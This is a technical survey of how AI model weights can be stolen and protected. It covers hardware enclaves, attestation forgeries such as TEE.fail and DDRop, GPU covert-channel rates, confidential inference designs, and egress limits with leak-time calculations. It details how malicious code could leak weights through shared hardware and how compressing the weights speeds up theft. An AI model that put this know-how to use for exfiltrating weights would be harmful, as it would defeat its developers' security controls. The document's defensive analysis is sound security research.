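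The planned proof covers only domains that never communicate. A useful system usually needs at least a one-way link, and this link recreates the problem that led to the NRL Pump, now inside a single computer. If Low writes to a page of memory that High may read, High's reads can displace some of Low's data from the cache, and Low can detect the resulting delay.

Sison listed three workarounds that a student, Varun Sethu, evaluated in 2025. Copying the data between separate pages is slow, setting aside colors for shared pages wastes cache space, and trying to reset the cache by loading other data still leaks information. The team is now using an experimental RISC-V cache that can flush one domain's part at a time, and is adding padding to hide how long the flush takes.

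### Domains that run at the same time

Time protection assumes that domains take turns. It does not close the memory-bus channel between domains running at the same time on different cores. The designers thought closing this channel was probably impossible on the hardware of the time. Intel processors could limit each core's share of memory traffic, but only approximately, which is not enough to stop a sender that is deliberately leaking data.

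The proposed solution for confinement is to let only one domain use the processor at a time, on all its cores. The proof assumes a single core because the verification of seL4 for several cores is unfinished. Hyper-threading must also be off, unless both programs on a core belong to the same domain.

The method also does not cover memory controllers and other components outside the processor chip, or physical signals such as heat and power use. It does not hide variations in a program's running time from someone allowed to receive its output. For example, a model service might take longer over some requests than others, and its users could measure the difference however well the kernel separated the domains.

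An operator could use time protection to keep a small, less trusted program from receiving signals from the program that handles the weights. But the two would have to take turns using the whole processor, so a busy model service would lose processor time whenever the small program ran. Running the small program on a separate computer would avoid this loss.

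## Hardware enclaves and the accelerators that hold model weights

seL4 can separate programs only on a machine whose owner installs it and does not tamper with it. A company that rents servers for its AI model may not want to trust the cloud provider with the weights. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let a program work on secret data without revealing it to whoever runs the machine. The program runs in a hardware enclave, meaning memory and computation that the processor shields from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. A weight enclave is larger. It is an isolated zone of a data center where a company keeps and uses unencrypted weights, and it may contain many hardware enclaves.

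### Memory encryption and isolation

AMD's current design, SEV-SNP, and Intel's, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), both put a whole virtual machine in the enclave. Intel's older SGX protects only selected parts of a program. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that TDX will replace it.

*Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, explains AMD's method of protecting virtual machines from the hypervisor. Each virtual machine gets a random encryption key when it starts. The processor encrypts the machine's private data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so a hypervisor that reads this memory gets only scrambled bytes. Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from overwriting the data or replacing it with an old copy, so the processor also keeps a table of the owner of each four-kilobyte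 memory page, and only the owner can write to a page. In AMD's benchmarks, these protections reduced performance by about 2% to 4%.

With TDX, a small trusted program called the TDX module sits between the hypervisor and the protected virtual machines. According to Intel (2026), the hardware marks each block of memory that belongs to an enclave. Other software that reads a marked block gets a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted data. In an optional mode called cryptographic integrity, the processor also stores a check value with each block so it can detect changes made in memory or on the memory bus.

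### Attestation

A customer cannot see whether a distant server has these features turned on. Attestation is a signed proof of what code an enclave is running and on what kind of hardware. On an AMD server, a virtual machine can use it to obtain the key to an encrypted disk:

1. The hypervisor loads the virtual machine's initial code, which is not secret. A separate controller on the chip, the security processor, calculates a hash of the code, a short value that works like a fingerprint.
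2. The virtual machine creates a private key and a matching public key. It asks the security processor for a report that includes a hash of the public key.
3. The security processor adds the hash of the code and the firmware versions, then signs the report with a key unique to that chip.
4. A key server checks the signature against a certificate from AMD and compares the report with the values it expects.
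5. If everything matches, the server uses the public key to send the disk key, which only that virtual machine can decrypt.

The customer no longer has to trust the cloud provider but does have to trust AMD, which makes the chip, signs the firmware and issues the certificate.

### Confidential mode on accelerators

Large models run on accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), because ordinary processors are too slow. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) compared the two using an eight-billion-parameter model. A request took about 11 seconds in a TDX enclave on an ordinary processor and 0.4 seconds on an NVIDIA H20 GPU in confidential mode.

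The cloud provider typically assigns a whole GPU to one protected virtual machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential mode, explains that NVIDIA treats the connection between the processor and the GPU as untrusted, so the system encrypts traffic between them. The virtual machine handles all the secret data before it reaches the GPU and controls the GPU's settings. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine therefore does not have to break the GPU's protection.

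On older systems, the virtual machine has to encrypt data and copy it into memory that the hypervisor can read before a device can access it, and the extra copying takes time. AMD's SEV-TIO and Intel's TDX Connect extend the enclave to approved devices. With SEV-TIO, for example, a device can read and write a virtual machine's private memory directly.

### Keeping the host out and keeping the program in

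A hardware enclave keeps the host from reading a program's data, whereas confinement keeps the program from passing that data to the host or anyone else. Documents from AMD and Intel show that they designed for the first aim. AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP (2020) treats the virtual machine as "fully trusted" and responsible for "protecting itself and its interfaces". Intel's security specification for Linux in a TDX enclave likewise includes all the software inside the enclave in the trusted computing base.

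A Trojan horse inside a hardware enclave may not need a covert channel. Under SEV-SNP, the virtual machine controls which pages are private and which it shares with the hypervisor, so malicious code inside it can copy the weights to a shared page without the hardware blocking it.

Attestation does not prevent this. It shows that the enclave started with the expected code, which helps only if someone has checked that the code is safe. The attested hash also covers only what the enclave started with, so it stays the same if an attacker later takes over the program through a bug.

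Even if the operator blocks these open routes, the program can still signal through its timing, its load on the machine and its permitted outputs. Lampson's rules rely on a supervisor that will not help a confined program leak, but a hardware enclave is meant for machines where the hypervisor may be hostile. A hostile hypervisor is an unusually good receiver because it decides when the virtual machine runs and can watch which pages of memory it uses. The program can send ten bits by choosing which of 1,024 pages to access. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* notes that attestation proves the identity of the code "rather than bounding microarchitectural or traffic leakage".

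Encryption also prevents an honest operator from looking inside the enclave for signs of a Trojan horse. But AMD guarantees that the operator's hypervisor can always interrupt a virtual machine or shut it down. The operator can also delay or limit the enclave's network traffic without being able to read it.

### What the manufacturers exclude

According to AMD's white paper, attacks through side channels in the processor's data structures are "not specifically prevented by any hardware means". The hardware also doesn't stop a host from identifying a running program by its memory accesses and performance. Encryption protects the data if someone removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere, but attacks on the memory bus while the machine is running are "out of scope".

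Recent statements keep to this position. In February and May 2026, researchers described tools for tracing what protected virtual machines do. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026) and *TDXRay* (2026) both classify the techniques as known, documented and out of scope. Google's security team made a similar choice when it reviewed TDX 1.5, leaving out attacks that reveal a virtual machine's memory accesses "despite the known risk of side-channel attacks".

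AMD advises developers to write programs whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. This helps prevent accidental leaks but does not stop a Trojan horse written to leak secrets.

The manufacturers sometimes fix problems they have excluded from their threat models. AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor and restrict its use of performance counters, which closes two of the paths in the February report. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates for a flaw that requires physical access to exploit. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the flaw as outside the threat model and the updates as an additional layer of defense.

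Short product descriptions can make hardware protection sound broader than it is. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* says that TDX protects virtual machines from "the host and physical attacks", but doesn't mention that Intel excludes some of the physical attacks that researchers have since carried out.

### Attacks on memory and attestation

Several of these attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue announced TEE.fail, an attack that reads encrypted data as it crosses the bus to DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the attack builds a dictionary that matches encrypted values to the originals, a method that works when the data has few possible values.

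The researchers extracted attestation keys this way. They told SecurityWeek that the attack also breaks attestation for NVIDIA GPUs, which relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. Someone with the keys can run work on a GPU outside any enclave and still present valid proof that the work is running inside one. Intel replied that such attacks remained out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation, for the same reason.

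TEE.fail only reads traffic on the memory bus. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) describes an interposer that also interferes with that traffic. The processor can check that data in memory is encrypted but not that it is the latest version, so if the interposer discards a write, the old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly.

In TDX's default mode, they used this to put another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory unencrypted. They could also start their own virtual machine and replace its recorded hash with that of a trusted program. The optional cryptographic integrity mode prevents the first attack but not the forged hash.

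AMD's white paper had excluded attacks on live memory as "very complex" and requiring "a significant level of local access and resources". The parts for DDRop cost $159, not counting development and labor. The attacker must still control the server's software and briefly visit the server to install the board. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that data center staff, someone in the supply chain, or a government with legal powers could get that access.

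Physical security does not stop every attack, because some use only software. *Mior* (2026) describes one on SEV-SNP in which a malicious host prevents the security processor from setting up critical memory protections, then reads and changes a virtual machine's memory or forges its attestation report. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover data that a protected virtual machine leaves in the cache of an AMD processor, a flaw AMD has registered as CVE-2026-40671.

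A valid attestation report can also come from a machine other than the one the client is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can show a client a legitimate server's report and divert the connection to a compromised server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected systems including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

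For model weights, forged attestation is probably the most serious of these problems. A key server that accepts a forged report sends the decryption key to the attacker's machine. The attacker then needs only a copy of the encrypted weights, which may be in ordinary cloud storage, and doesn't have to extract the weights through a slow covert channel.

Tracing memory accesses threatens users' prompts more than the weights. *OTRO* (2026) describes how the TDXRay attack recovered prompts from a TDX enclave with over 90% similarity, although all the memory stayed encrypted. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up pieces of the text in a table, and the entries it reads reveal the words. A model generally reads its weights in an order that does not depend much on their values, so the same method should reveal little about them. However, a Trojan horse can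 leak the weights by reading memory in an order that encodes them.

### Covert channels within and between accelerators

A GPU contains many processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, that work in parallel. Two programs that share a unit also share the circuits that fetch data from memory, so each can slow the other down. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) measured a covert channel through these circuits on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, with one sender and one receiver in every unit.

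Covert channels also exist between separate GPUs. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) used a cache on one GPU that a program on another GPU could affect. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) and *NVBleed* used competition for NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. The figures in the last column of the table are not adjusted for errors.

| Measurement | Hardware | Shared component | Bits per second | Error rate | One terabyte |
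|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* | One H100 | Memory-access circuits | 44 million | Under 1% | 2.1 days |
| Same | One A100 | Same | 27 million | Under 1% | 3.4 days |
| Same | One V100 | Same | 20 million | Under 1% | 4.6 days |
| *Spy in the GPU-box* | Several NVIDIA GPUs | Level 2 cache | 31.6 million | 1.3% | 2.9 days |
| *NVBleed* | Google Cloud machine | NVLink | 70,590 | 4.78% | 3.6 years |
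| *NVBleed* | NVIDIA DGX-1 server | NVLink | 60,710 | 1.86% | 4.2 years |
| *Beyond the Bridge* | Two V100s | NVLink | 45,500 | 3.22% | 5.6 years |

At 127,000 bits per second, a terabyte takes two years to leak. The NVLink channels run at roughly half that rate or less. The H100 channel runs at about 350 times the 127,000-bit rate and about 90 times the best recent figure for a processor cache.

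The rate within a GPU has risen with each generation, partly because newer GPUs have more units. The V100 has 80, the A100 has 108 and the H100 has 132. The average rate per unit also rose, from about 250,000 bits per second on the V100 and A100 to 333,000 on the H100.

An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights might occupy 16 H100s. With a receiver on each one, a thief could get the whole model in a little over three hours.

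Encrypting the traffic does not close these channels, because the receiver measures delays and never reads the other program's data. Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs recommend turning off an accelerator's performance counters during confidential work, but a program can presumably still time its own memory reads.

As on cloud servers, the most direct defense is not to share the hardware, which may waste little capacity if the model service is busy. The GPUs that hold parts of one model need fast links to each other, so the operator should also keep less trusted programs off every GPU on those links. Removing the link between two GPUs in the same server may not isolate them, since *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a channel through the host's memory.

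NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one GPU among several users, giving each user separate processing units and a separate share of memory. Programs in different partitions cannot use the channel measured on the H100, because it requires them to share a processing unit. But partitioning protects only the parts of the chip that it divides, as with the divided caches on cloud servers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites research from 2023 that found flaws in this isolation involving the GPU's translation buffers, the same kind of component that leaked on one of the processors tested with seL4.

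### An inference service with encrypted weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a company could run a model on someone else's servers without giving the server's owner the weights. Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers. The design has an enclave program that loads and runs the model, and ordinary programs on the host that carry its messages. The enclave can communicate only through one predefined tunnel to the host. It works as follows:

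1. The company encrypts the weights, which can then go into ordinary cloud storage.
2. The host starts the enclave and passes it the encrypted weights.
3. The enclave sends an attestation report, with a temporary public key, to a key management system.
4. The key management system checks the report, encrypts the weight key with the public key and returns it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights, loads the model and answers requests.

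The weights have to be unencrypted somewhere, because methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models. Where they are exposed depends on how the accelerator connects to the enclave:

| Arrangement | Places where the weights are unencrypted |
|---|---|
| The accelerator has its own enclave and gets the key itself | The accelerator |
| The processor and the accelerator each have an enclave | Both enclaves, but not the connection between them |
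| Only the processor has an enclave, and the accelerator is attached to it | The processor's enclave, the accelerator and the connection |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the last arrangement as "not airtight" because someone may be able to observe the connection. The first arrangement exposes the weights least, because the programs on the main processor only pass along data they cannot read.

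The company must also decide where to keep the key management system. A cloud provider's own system is convenient, but an attacker who takes over the company's administrator account could change its rules and decrypt the weights. Running the system on the company's own server avoids that risk, but the company then has to build and secure it. The system can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this is effectively a requirement for the top two of the five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. Those two levels are for models that well-resourced states may try to steal. Such a system is hard to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage.

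For especially risky models, the company can keep the key management system offline and connect it only when an enclave needs to load the weights. This gives an attacker less time to use a forged attestation report.

### How the design deals with leaks from inside

The enclave program must be able to decrypt the weights, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that it use them only to run the model. To verify this, they say everyone involved should be able to read the source code. Everyone should also be able to build the program and check that the result is identical to the version in use, since an attacker could otherwise add malicious code during the build.

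In Lampson's terms, the design trusts the program instead of confining it. This is more reasonable for a small program than a large one, and the same loader can serve many models without frequent changes. But the enclave also contains software from other organizations, which may include the Linux kernel and machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing as much of this software as possible and auditing the rest.

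A bug can also make a non-malicious program dangerous. The enclave has to process data from outside, and a mistake in the code that reads this data could let an attacker take control. An attacker might also run an old enclave program with a known flaw if the key management system still accepts its attestation, so the company has to revoke each old version's access to the key.

### Risks outside the company's control

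Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list risks in the components the company depends on. The enclave hardware or the accelerator may have flaws, including side channels. A supplier may deliver tampered equipment, and an attacker may steal the keys that sign attestation reports. TEE.fail demonstrated such a theft four months after the paper appeared. The company can install updates promptly and, for the most sensitive models, employ experts to look for unknown flaws, but it cannot fix the chips itself.

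A thief may also copy the encrypted weights and wait for a way to decrypt them. The risk depends on how long the weights stay valuable. If the key takes ten years to break, the thief gets a ten-year-old model, which may have little commercial value but could still have dangerous capabilities.

The paper does not cover the security of the links between accelerators, where NVBleed and Beyond the Bridge found covert channels. It also sets no limit on how much information the enclave may send out. The tunnel would be a convenient place to set one, since all the enclave's intended traffic passes through it. A limit there would not affect signals sent through shared hardware, so the operator would also have to control which programs run beside the model.

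## Capping what can leave an enclave that holds model weights

All the intended traffic in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design passes through one tunnel, so an operator could limit how much data leaves through it. This cap, called an egress limit, can protect the weights because a frontier model's weights fill a terabyte or more, while a written answer usually takes a few kilobytes. If the tunnel is fast enough for the answers but would need years to carry the weights, even an attacker who controls every server behind it cannot steal the weights through it while they are still valuable.

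### A device between the servers and the outside

Ryan Greenblatt worked out the idea for commercial AI services in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), a post from an AI safety research group. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company keeps the weights in an inner data center, and every outgoing cable passes through a limiting device.
2. Users' requests come in, and the servers compute the answers.
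3. The device counts everything that leaves, whatever it contains.
4. Once the outgoing data has used up an allowance, the device holds back the rest until the allowance refills.

The device can enforce the limit without understanding the traffic or recognizing an attack. A message of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so its content cannot convey more than *n* bits about the weights, however a Trojan horse encodes them. Lampson suggested bounding the capacity of covert channels, but a designer has to find those channels first. An egress limit covers the content of everything that crosses the link, including data hidden in answers, even if the designer doesn't know how it is hidden.

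A limiter also leaves the operator with less code to trust. Roy Rinberg, a Harvard researcher who wrote the post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), estimated in the discussion below it that a limiter should need fewer than 200 lines of code. By comparison, the seL4 kernel has 8,830 lines of C, and its proofs took years. An operator could even use a wire too slow to carry more data than the cap allows.

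To avoid relying on a single device, Greenblatt's proposal uses optical splitters to copy the outgoing signal to several separate monitors, some of them built from different hardware in case one manufacturer's chips contain a backdoor. The monitors have no internet connection and show their counts on a display that staff can read. The cables themselves should be slow enough that the weights could not leave quickly even if every monitor failed.

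### The time needed to send a terabyte

An attacker needs at least *S*/*R* seconds to send *S* bits over a link that carries *R* bits per second. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits.

| Outgoing rate | Amount per day | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s | 11 kilobytes | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits/s | 1.1 megabytes | 2,500 years |
| 10,000 bits/s | 108 megabytes | 25 years |
| 127,000 bits/s | 1.4 gigabytes | 2 years |
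| 1 million bits/s | 10.8 gigabytes | 93 days |
| 9.3 million bits/s | 100 gigabytes | 10 days |
| 93 million bits/s | 1 terabyte | 1 day |

The Orange Book classed covert channels faster than 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth. A channel a hundred times faster would still take 25 years to leak a terabyte, by which time the model would be long out of date. For bulk weights, an operator can therefore ignore most of the channels that worried the designers of Multics and Secure Xenix, but can't ignore those in modern shared hardware. The cache channel that researchers ran on Amazon's cloud in 2017 would leak a terabyte in eight months, and the fastest channel measured inside an H100 accelerator would take about two days.

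Delay hurts a thief who wants model weights, because new models keep making the old ones less valuable. This weakens Proctor and Neumann's objection that slowing a leak only makes a spy wait longer. Rinberg gives two years as an example of a delay after which the theft might no longer matter. A looser limit can still help if it gives the company time to detect and stop the attack.

### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 draft

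Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the systems that hold its weights. They were among more than 100 security controls introduced with Claude Opus 4, its first model under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Security systems can block unusually heavy outgoing traffic. The company expected to reach limits low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, but did not claim to have reached them.

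In the full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic describes the control as experimental and gives no figure for the limit. Introducing the control had already forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic also thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as preparation. The ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that target the company specifically or insiders who can already get access to systems that process the weights.

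Anthropic has since revised the policy behind these protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. This does not strictly commit it to keeping an egress limit, because the 2025 standard's list of expected perimeter controls includes encryption, physical security and monitoring, but not egress limits.

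*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter, physical limit on all data leaving a weight enclave. Hardware would enforce the limit, so that the weights stay in even if nobody detects the attack. The proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels, for systems that might withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations.

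The document is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and no company has to follow it. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Each organization would choose its own limit, low enough to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales" given the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Gligor took much the same position in 1993, when he left the limits on covert channels to the officials who approved each system.

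Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as a set of additions to NIST's catalog of safeguards. They put the limit under SC-7(10), a control for preventing data theft. The draft's communications section has no entry for SC-31, the control on covert channels. They say SL5 needs many controls the draft leaves out, so a later version may add SC-31.

Under the draft, each weight enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Anything too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This would seriously hinder training one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. The draft suggests, as a speculative example, that some kinds of training could exchange updates once a day on physical media, but it lists the problem among its open questions.

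### Daily text as large as the model

An egress limit has to be higher than the service's legitimate traffic. Thiergart and colleagues say that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that otherwise the organization needs other controls.

Greenblatt expected the condition to hold, at least roughly, for a company's best model, because if the company expected the model to generate far more text than it was trained on, spending more on training would probably have been worthwhile. Greenblatt concluded that a model's total lifetime output would probably be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and that compression might make up the difference.

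Greenblatt imagined GPT-6, then two generations away, writing a short book for every person on Earth. That would take about 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces. If compression reduced each token to a tenth of a bit, all the books would fit in 10 terabytes. Greenblatt assumed that the model's weights would take up 100 terabytes, ten times as much as the books.

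Both assumptions were generous. Fabien Roger ran an experiment with small models for the post, and the text compressed to a little under one bit per token. Greenblatt doubted that the same method would reach a tenth of a bit without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the model. Weights have also grown less than Greenblatt assumed. In 2026, a reader of Rinberg's post estimated that frontier models took up 1 to 10 terabytes, and Rinberg largely agreed.

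Rinberg compared the weights with a day's text instead of a lifetime's. The post estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of one model, so a limit just high enough for that text would delay a thief by about a day. The estimate starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. Rinberg assumed two bytes per token, counted half the tokens as output and multiplied by four to scale from OpenRouter to OpenAI. But a trillion tokens at two bytes each is two terabytes, not the 500 gigabytes in Rinberg's working. With that corrected, the same assumptions give about four terabytes of output a day, and a thief could take a terabyte of weights in six hours.

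The reader used other public figures to estimate 1 to 10 terabytes of text per day for each data center. Combined with the range for the weights, that puts the minimum theft time between about two and a half hours and ten days. These are rough guesses from outside the companies, which could replace them with exact counts.

A thief would need the entire link to steal the weights in the minimum time, and customers would quickly notice if their answers stopped arriving. If the thief can use only a fraction *f* of the link, the time becomes *S*/(*f* · *R*), where *S* is the size of the weights and *R* is the link's capacity. For example, stealing one terabyte takes ten days if the thief can use a tenth of a link that carries one terabyte a day.

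However, a service also needs spare capacity for busy periods. Suppose it sends an average of one terabyte a day and has a daily limit of two. On an average day, a thief can send out another terabyte without delaying any answers, and only someone watching the total would notice. Rinberg suggests a common method that allows short bursts above the normal rate but puts a hard cap on the total over a longer period, such as a day. The daily cap can then stay closer to the normal total.

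The limit in the SL5 draft is easier to apply than one on a public chatbot, because the draft's network has no connection to the public. The draft is mainly for companies whose models do AI research internally. But automated research also produces a lot of text and code, and the draft places the models' experiments outside the weight enclaves, so instructions for those experiments have to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave, combining results inside the enclave, and sending out only a high-level plan that less capable models outside can carry out.

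### Several sites and several copies

A popular model runs in many places, each with its own copy of the weights, and a thief can take a different part from each. If ten data centers may each send out 100 gigabytes a day, together they can send a terabyte in a day, which would take one of them ten days. In the discussion of Rinberg's post, the extreme case is an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server could send out 100 gigabytes a day, stealing a terabyte of weights this way would take less than a minute and a half.

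The operator therefore has to set one limit for all the copies combined and divide it among the sites. To keep a full terabyte from leaking within two years, the combined limit has to be about 1.4 gigabytes a day, or 140 megabytes for each of ten sites. The monitors also have to compare their counts, since ten small leaks may each look like ordinary variation. The Multics defense had a similar weakness because it counted events separately for each process.

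### Smaller copies of the weights

The thief may not need to send the full terabyte. In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and found that the weights contained only a tenth to a half as much information as their stored size suggested. In principle, a thief could send an exact copy in a tenth to a half of the time.

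An inexact copy can be smaller still. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that companies need their compressed models to run efficiently, whereas a thief can accept a copy that needs further training before it works well. The table shows the MMLU scores of their compressed models after such training. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing gives about 25%.

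| Model | Bits per parameter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 48.5% |

Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression with little loss, although their figures work out to nearly 14-fold. The larger model lost much more, perhaps because it got only a twentieth as much training after compression. They also suggest that 100-fold compression may be possible. They base this on how closely the compressed numbers of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, but they did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. A careful operator should allow for at least a tenfold reduction, but nobody has shown how a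 hundredfold reduction would affect a frontier model.

They then estimated the effect on a theft from a public service. In their example, the model has 1.8 trillion parameters and takes up 3.6 terabytes, and the thief controls 200,000 of the service's 100 million daily accounts. A tenth of the data those accounts receive can carry stolen weights. Their assumptions give these times:

| What the average user receives each day | Full weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
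|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| The same, and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

If the company has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief has about a 0.25% chance of getting the full weights out through text alone. Compressing the weights 32-fold raises that chance to 83%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, and a real company would presumably be more likely to notice a faster theft. Judging by the small model's score at 0.58 bits, a model compressed this much would also be noticeably worse than the original.

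The type of output matters even more than compression, because answers are much smaller than weights only when they are text. By these estimates, a single compressed image of 1.5 megabytes is as large as 500 pages of text. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the language model's servers from those that produce images, speech or video, and limiting the traffic between them, so that the link out of the language model has to carry only text. This doesn't protect the weights of the image or video model, which needs a faster link of its own.

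Operators can also try to make the weights harder to compress or reassemble. Additional training for this purpose made a small model only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Greenblatt suggested regularly rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could easily undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model looked much harder. They preferred to mark each copy with a hidden label that records when and where it was in use. This can help the company trace a stolen copy, but they did not test whether a thief could remove the label.

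### Smaller answers

The company can compress its legitimate text too, and then set a lower cap on outgoing data. The usual approach puts a small, less sensitive language model on both sides of the link. The small model predicts each token, and the servers send only the information needed to correct its predictions.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this can go. The table applies its results to a service that produces a terabyte of text a day, assuming the link has no spare capacity.

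| Treatment of the text | Size compared with the original | Outgoing data per day | Minimum time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 terabyte | 1 day |
| Compression with a general small model | 18% | 180 gigabytes | 5.6 days |
| Compression with a small model adapted to the topic | 9% | 90 gigabytes | 11 days |
| Short rewrite, then compression | About 3% | 30 gigabytes | 33 days |
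| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06% to 0.4% | 0.6 to 4 gigabytes | 8 months to 4.6 years |

The 18% and 9% figures come from real conversations with chatbots, and the user gets exactly the text the large model wrote. But both sides of the link have to make identical predictions, because small numerical differences between machines can make the rest of a message unreadable. A company would therefore have to control its hardware and software closely.

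The short rewrites came from mathematics and programming problems, where a reader can check whether the rewrite preserved the answer. In the last row, a small model instead drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, the large model answers them, and the small model revises its draft. Only the ten answers have to leave the enclave, because the large model can derive the questions itself.

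On problems that only the stronger models could solve at first, the method corrected 23% to 72% of the small model's answers on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Much of the improvement on the easier tests came from the small model checking its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 19% of its answers when it answered its own questions and 23% when the large model answered them. The large model was also given the correct solution before answering, which it would not have in ordinary use. Rinberg says in the accompanying post that the method isn't ready for a real service.

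The savings from compressing text and compressing weights can largely cancel out. If a company compresses its outgoing text to 9% of its original size, it can cut its limit from a terabyte to 90 gigabytes a day. At that limit, a thief who compresses a terabyte of weights 16-fold, to 62.5 gigabytes, could send them out in about 17 hours. A company that planned for the uncompressed weights would expect the theft to take 11 days.

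Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that the limits would be a useful defense even without guaranteeing that. These were personal estimates after perhaps 30 to 50 hours of thought, and no security specialist had reviewed them. The later figures support ranking the second outcome as more likely. For a large public text service, a limit alone delays a thief by hours or weeks, which helps only if the company detects the theft in that time. Forcing a break-in looks realistic mainly for a model with few users or very short answers.

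### Keys, adapters and research ideas

A rate limit that protects a terabyte does not protect a secret of a few hundred bits. Encrypted copies of the weights often exist outside the enclave, and the key that decrypts them is typically 256 bits long. At 0.1 bits per second, the rate above which the Orange Book recommended auditing, the key leaks in about 43 minutes. A thief who already has the encrypted weights can then decrypt them. The table compares the key with other secrets at the rates of two slow covert channels and at the limit that would protect a terabyte for two years.

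| Secret | Size in bits | At 0.1 bit/s | At 100 bits/s | At 127,000 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 43 minutes | 3 seconds | 2 milliseconds |
| One-page description of a method | 24,000 | 3 days | 4 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| Training program of 50,000 lines | 16 million | 5 years | 2 days | 2 minutes |
| Adapter of 100 megabytes | 800 million | 250 years | 3 months | 1.7 hours |
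| One terabyte of weights | 8 trillion | 2.5 million years | 2,500 years | 2 years |

The page has 3,000 characters and the program has 40 characters per line, with eight bits per character.

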